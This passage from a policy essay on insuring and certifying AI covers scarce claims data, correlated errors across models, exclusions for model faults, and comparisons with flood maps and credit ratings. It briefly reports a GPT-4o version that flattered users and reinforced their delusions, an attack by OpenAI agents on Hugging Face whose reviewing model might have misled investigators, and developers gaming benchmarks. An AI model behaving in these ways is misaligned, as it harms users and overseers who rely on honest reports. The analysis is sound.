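An insurer needs claims to check its prices, and there are hardly any yet. Xu and colleagues had to use simulated customers because no history of settled claims for AI agents exists. Waiting for one won't fully solve the problem, because the number of claims varies by chance from year to year. If an insurer covered 100 hospitals that all used the first referral tool, it would expect about 20 claims a year, but could easily see anything from 11 to 29. For the rival tool it would expect 10, with a likely range of 4 to 16, so a year with 15 claims could come from either tool. By the time the insurer had enough years of claims to tell the two apart, the vendor would probably have changed the model several times.

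Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to rely on tests of the current system until there is enough claims data. They suggest realistic trials to estimate how often the system fails and deliberate attacks to find out how badly. This is probably the best available answer, but it shares some of the problems with benchmarks, since a company that wants a low premium has a strong incentive to prepare for the insurer's tests. If the tests understate the risk, the insurer will at least learn this eventually from claims.

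Testing can also cost too much for small policies. A thorough test costing $20,000 would make sense for a policy with a $500,000 premium but not for a clinic paying $5,000. Trout and colleagues hope that AI developers and cloud companies will eventually share data on how customers use their models, so that insurers can monitor small customers cheaply. Insurers would then rely on information from the companies whose models they were judging.

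Faults in a widely used model are a harder problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on, so one bad update can reach thousands of insured companies at once. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and reinforced their delusions, and withdrew it about a week later.

An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so it can safely charge $12.5 million a year in total. But if the 1% is the chance of a fault in a model that all 1,000 customers use, the insurer will, on average, pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would need 80 years of premiums to cover the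 bad year.

This is less likely in practice because developers run several different models, many software firms keep a second developer's model as a backup, and developers have fixed security flaws quickly. A backup works well when a model stops responding, but much less well when its answers become slightly worse, because nobody knows to switch.

Insurers mostly handle shared faults by setting low limits or excluding them, and Trout and colleagues think excluding losses caused by the underlying model is the most workable approach today. Under that exclusion, the referral tool vendor's insurer would pay if the vendor's instructions caused the missed letters. If the developer's model caused them, the insurer wouldn't pay and the developer would owe at most a year's fees, so the vendor and the hospital would have almost no insurance against the developer's mistakes.

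It would also be hard to tell the two apart. The insurer might have to run the same letters through the model without the vendor's software, then check the instructions and any data the vendor had added. Without good records of what the tool did, the exclusion would mainly lead to arguments about whose fault the loss was.

Competition makes exclusions more attractive to insurers, because rivals can copy what an insurer learns from paying for careful testing or from the claims data it publishes. American law already lets insurers pool claims data, but they don't always do it. Customers may not pay for careful work either. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, over 90% of business leaders said they wanted insurance for generative AI, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for it. But 10% on top of an ordinary policy may be far less than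 the cover costs.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance reduces harm overall. Insurance can make companies more careful through inspections, conditions and risk-based prices, but it can also make them less careful because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Trout argues that insurers can help most with disasters that hurt outsiders, because a company that would go bankrupt anyway has little reason to limit the damage further. They can help least when accidents are small or harm a company's own customers, since the company already loses business when its products fail.

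On this view, insurance would do more about a catastrophe caused by a leading developer's model than about ordinary mistakes in a referral tool. The patient's case complicates this, because the patient is outside the sale but suffers a fairly ordinary accident. Trout, who also works for AIUC but did the research without its funding, doubts that the market will produce the useful kind of insurance on its own. He proposes that governments require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialized insurer they jointly own. Governments would also forbid them from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. With a jointly owned insurer, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters and so have a reason to inspect their precautions, as American nuclear operators began to do with one another after Three Mile Island.

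## Where the comparison between flood maps and AI benchmarks holds and fails

Flood maps and AI benchmarks leave out risk in similar ways, but what happens to that risk afterwards is quite different. Mortgages have prices that economists can study and a guarantor that takes on most of the default risk. AI has neither, and a fault in one model can reach thousands of businesses at once. Certificates that developers pay for are more like the credit ratings that banks bought before the 2008 financial crisis than like flood maps.

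| Case | What did the measure leave out? | Who knew? | Who bears the loss? | Did a price move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm surge areas | Places a strong hurricane could flood, at unknown odds | Perhaps some home buyers | Households, then whoever holds or guarantees the loan | Perhaps house prices |
| Loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Over a third of the riskiest 1% of properties | Lenders, to a small degree | Households, then Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Interest rates barely, guarantee fees not at all |
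| Credit risk transfers | Not tested (the study used hurricane risk by county) | Investors, after the storms | Investors, up to a limit | Yes, for two or three months |
| New Orleans | Risk at homes that left the flood zone | Probably large banks | Households, then whoever holds or guarantees the loan | Interest rates, for under two years |
| Medical AI | How tools perform with real patients and users | No good evidence that developers did | Patients and hospitals | No price data |
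| Leaderboards | Unpublished attempts and memorized answers | Developers, about their own testing | Businesses that rely on the scores | No price data |
| Certificate laws | How well a finished product does its job | Too early to know | Injured people, if a law protects the developer | Too early to know |
| Contracts and insurance | What a failure costs a particular customer | Nobody fully | Mostly the deployer | A few insurers charge for AI |

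None of the eight cases provides good evidence of all three things people tend to suspect, that a seller knows about a particular risk, picks out the products that have it and sells them at too high a price. Non-bank lenders come closest, but within a neighborhood they were only 0.2 percentage points more likely to sell a flood-prone loan than a safe one.

In the mortgage half of the table, economists could see prices but had to guess what lenders knew. In the AI leaderboard half, it is fairly clear what developers knew, but nobody has shown whether that knowledge affected what customers paid.

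The clearest price movement came from investors in credit risk transfers, who had their own money at stake and could set their own prices. Fannie Mae also knew about flood risk and stood to lose money, but government policy kept its fee uniform. Better tests alone therefore probably wouldn't lead to AI risk being priced, because someone would also have to bear the loss and be free to charge for it.

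### Three likenesses

FEMA drew its maps to run an insurance program, and people in the housing market then began using them as a general guide to flood risk. The use of benchmarks has spread in a similar way. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes buyers using scores to choose a model, and investors and foundations using them to decide where to put money. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) says regulators use them too, and warns that if contamination and gaming are widespread, rules based on benchmark scores rest on unreliable evidence.

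This likeness holds, and the problem is worse in AI, because the map at least describes the house that secures the loan, while a benchmark score describes a model and the hospital buys a product built around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists several ways an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead about a company's overall risk. Auditors may examine the best-behaved model but not a riskier internal one. The company may change the instructions, filters or tools around a model after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that misreads a date does little harm in a chat, but it could cancel an operation if connected to the hospital's booking system.

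The second similarity is that a threshold replaces a continuous risk. This holds for certificates and laws but mostly not for benchmarks, which give a score, such as 92%, rather than a pass or fail. Langenbucher (2026) notes in *AI Gatekeepers* that the EU presumes a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10^25 calculations. A developer can avoid this presumption by training almost the same model with slightly fewer calculations.

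Hiring has a similar threshold. Insurance Business' *Could AI actually escape human control?* explains that US agencies use the term "adverse impact" when a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most-selected group's. If a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 41% of Black applicants, the ratio is 82%, which is above the threshold. A second tool that selects 50% and 39% falls below it, with a ratio of 78%, even though the two tools treat Black applicants almost equally badly.

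Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, proposes that certifiers publish their testing methods and give each client either a short certificate or a score. A score would be more informative, just as a homeowner learns more from a flood probability than from a line on a map.

The third similarity is that the seller may know more than the buyer. This holds for how the tool was prepared for the benchmark, but the referral tool's developer has never seen the hospital's letters, so the hospital is better placed to find out how many urgent ones the tool misses. Insurers may know least of all. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers can't see which models their customers run, what the customers use them for, or whether the safeguards customers claim to have exist. Adverse selection could then come from the customers if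 the hospitals with the worst tools are the keenest to buy insurance.

### What is easier and what is harder with AI

People respond to a flood map, though the flood doesn't. A builder can make a house safer by raising it above the expected flood level. New Orleans lobbied for years to shrink its flood zone, but lobbying may only move the line on the map. AI developers can respond in both ways. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes them adjusting how they train models in response to benchmark results. Training that improves the skill the benchmark is meant to test is like raising the house. If the model has only memorized answers, a higher score is like a redrawn line. A buyer can't tell from the score which of these happened, which makes the AI problem harder.

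The lack of a loss history also makes AI risk harder to estimate, but only for some failures. FEMA can combine records of past hurricanes with the physics of moving water, but insurers have hardly any AI claims to study. CSIS points out that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and AI is changing faster.

Common AI failures, however, are much easier to measure than floods. A hospital could run the referral tool on 400 old letters that doctors had judged urgent and have the results in days. If the tool missed 20 of them, its true miss rate would probably be between 3% and 8%. Rare, expensive failures are harder to measure, because a hospital can't detect them with a few hundred letters.

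A flaw is easier to fix when the developer hosts the model. Protecting New Orleans took years, whereas OpenAI took about a week to withdraw the version of GPT-4o that flattered users. With open weights, anyone can download the model's files and run them privately. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the old copies or make people replace them. Stolen weights are worse, because the thief can also run them without the developer's safeguards.

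Hosting has a drawback for certification, though. An update that fixes one fault can introduce another, and the certificate may describe a version that no longer exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside assessments cover a system at a single point in time, and that companies often update their systems without giving assessors access to check them again. If a hospital runs open weights, the model stays the same until the hospital changes it, so the hospital's own test results remain valid for longer.

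AI risk is harder to price because it has no guarantor and no traded securities. An AI company's own bonds wouldn't solve this. Banks have been lobbying for investment-grade ratings for Anthropic and OpenAI once they go public, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*. Such a rating would describe whether the company can repay its lenders, but a solvent company's model can still miss urgent letters.

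*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggests that large AI accidents might lead to a market in catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens, so the interest they demand would put a visible price on the risk of that disaster. The price would cover only what the bond specifies, and the paper acknowledges that the event that triggers a payout may not match the actual losses. Such bonds wouldn't help with the referral tool, whose failures are too small and too scattered. AI has one advantage over mortgage lending, because no guarantor charges everybody the same fee and an insurer that can identify a bad tool is free to charge its owner more.

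Finally, flood maps impose legal requirements on borrowers, while most AI benchmarks have no legal force. This makes the AI problem easier for now, because buyers can ignore a bad benchmark and developers have less reason to lobby over it. That may change, as Eriksson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several of its provisions.

California, however, has moved away from giving certificates legal force. An earlier version of SB 813 would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise. CalMatters' summary of the final law mentions no such presumption. Instead, a state agency must act by January 2028 on choosing and regulating the verifiers. The governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day, which creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.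 A California certificate may still help a company win customers, but on this evidence it won't give developers the kind of legal benefit that New Orleans homeowners got from a better map.

### When different models make the same mistake

Floods are regional. After Hurricanes Harvey and Irma, less than 10% of the mortgages in any of Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's pools were in the disaster areas. A faulty model, by contrast, can fail on the same day at every business that uses it, a danger that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a single point of failure. Something similar already happens in hiring. Insurance Business describes a study in which different employers shared 42 hiring models, so an applicant rejected by one employer was likely to be rejected by others using the same model.

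An insurer could try to spread this risk by covering customers who use different developers' models, much as it might insure houses on different coasts. Recent evidence suggests this helps less than the insurer might hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of different models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

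Random choice is a weak baseline, because many questions have a tempting wrong answer that people would choose too. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern. If the key is wrong, two excellent models will both give the right answer, and the researchers will record a shared mistake. This would affect the best models most, since they make the fewest real errors. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés suited jobs, and the researchers treated any difference from the human rating as the model's error. An odd human rating would therefore make several models look wrong in the same way.

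Shared errors still limit how many mistakes a majority vote can correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote can't show which model that is.

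In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) show why adding models stops helping. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each trade not explained by the gap between price and true value. If that part has variance σ² for each model and an average correlation of ρ between models, its average across N models has variance (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². Adding models shrinks only the first term, so the variance never falls below ρσ².

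In the experiment, the variance for a single model was 0.021, and the second term, which averaging does not reduce, was 0.010. Averaging ten such models would lower the variance to about 0.011, and averaging a thousand would lower it only to about 0.010. If the models were independent, averaging ten would lower it to about 0.002.

More capable models again behaved more alike, while having the same developer made no significant difference. The result for developers is weak because seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them. Kim and colleagues tested far more models and found that having the same developer did matter, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points in the multiple-choice data. Buying from two developers therefore provides some protection, but probably not much if both sell leading models.

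Acting alike isn't always harmful. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with language models in a simulated market, prices moved closer to the true value. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, claiming that the share was worth 25% to 30% less than the figure shown. In markets with only language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. A shared false belief can therefore distort prices, but the experiment didn't measure how often one would arise in a real market, where traders read different things.

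The harm to people is also not entirely clear, because some of the applicants whom every employer rejected may have been unsuitable for the job. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview when each employer used a randomly chosen language model, compared with 0.3% (0.75^20) if the employers had ranked people at random. But if all 20 employers had the same perfect judgment, 75% would get no interview, none of them by mistake.

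Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes it more likely that some people are shut out of everything. They also warn against relying on the analogy to farmers who plant only one crop and risk losing it all to one disease.

They may be right about applicants, but an insurer still has to worry about claims that all arrive in the same year. Trout and colleagues add that a single court ruling widening liability could raise losses at many insured companies at once, without any change in the models. AI is therefore harder to insure than floods. Faults are easier to find in AI, though. When one hospital discovers that a model misses a certain kind of letter, every other hospital using the model can check for the same problem, whereas a homeowner in Ohio learns almost nothing from a flood in Houston.

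### Are credit ratings a closer comparison?

Before 2008, banks pooled risky mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. The official US inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" and concluded that the banks could not have sold the securities without their approval. Investors often relied on the ratings blindly. In some cases, investors were required to use the ratings, or regulators used them to decide how much capital a firm needed. The three largest agencies' combined yearly revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex securities, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

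AI certification resembles credit rating more than flood mapping. A homeowner can appeal to FEMA but can't hire a more lenient agency to draw the map. Under the schemes that Weil criticizes, developers would usually choose and pay their certifiers, and the businesses relying on the certificates might be several sales removed from the developer. A developer can also keep adjusting a model until it passes, much as a bank could change the mix of loans in a security to get a better rating. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, the AI insurance company AIUC discussed how to avoid the rating agencies' race to the bottom.

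The usual defense of letting clients pay their certifier is that the certifier needs to protect its reputation. One with 50 clients paying $100,000 each would risk $5 million a year to keep a single $100,000 client happy. Langenbucher explains that this can fail if one client provides much of the income, or if outsiders can't see when the certifier was wrong. Both are likely in AI. Few companies build the leading models, so a specialist certifier might have only five large clients and lose a fifth of its income by offending one. New certifiers also haven't yet built a reputation to protect.

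Evaluators depend on developers for more than fees. In 2026 the research group METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 of free credits for the work, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages between agents, and could not rule out that the model had misled it, because a version of the same model took part in the attack. The credits are less worrying than a rating agency's fee because they covered a cost and gave METR no profit. Relying on the developer's own model to examine the evidence seems a bigger problem.

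There are also good reasons to doubt the comparison. A credit rating predicts default, a fairly well-defined event, and investors eventually find out whether it happened. AI certifiers have to assess qualities such as fairness and explainability, which experts still define in different ways, under laws that keep changing. A bad certificate could therefore go unnoticed for longer than a bad rating, though it should do less damage to the wider economy. Banks had borrowed heavily to buy the rated securities, so their losses spread to other banks, but a hospital that buys a poor referral tool doesn't bankrupt other hospitals.

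The ratings also had some value. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends letting issuers pay for ratings, found that lower-rated mortgage securities did default more often over ten years, even during the crisis. But investors can't learn the level of risk from a ranking alone. If 20% of the top-rated securities defaulted and 60% of the lower-rated ones did, the ranking would be right, but investors who expected almost no defaults at the top would still lose a lot of money. Similarly, a benchmark can rank two AI models correctly and still leave a hospital unable to estimate how often the better one will fail.

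Some scholars want rating agencies and similar firms to pay for losses even when they were careful. Langenbucher argues that this rule would work badly for AI certifiers. They usually see only part of a system, and vague laws make lawsuits unpredictable and insurance expensive. Certifiers worried about liability might also demand excessive precautions. These objections are convincing for a certificate that calls a product "fair", but weaker for one that makes a measurable claim. If a certifier says that a tool missed fewer than 2% of urgent letters in a specified test, a court can check whether that was true.

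Langenbucher's most useful example comes from medical devices. A French company, PIP, filled breast implants with industrial silicone, although TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had assessed the company under EU rules. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that such a certifier had no general duty to inspect the factory unannounced or examine individual implants, and left compensation to national law. German courts cleared TÜV Rheinland, while French courts held it liable for the same conduct.

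The AI Act uses the same kind of accredited certifiers. It requires them to be independent, bars them from consulting work that could compromise their judgment, and makes them carry insurance. Langenbucher thinks the insurance probably covers only claims by the companies they certify, but she still prefers strict accreditation to strict liability. However, TÜV Rheinland was already accredited, and EU law didn't require surprise inspections of implant makers until after the scandal. An AI auditor that checks only a vendor's documents could similarly miss a bad referral tool.
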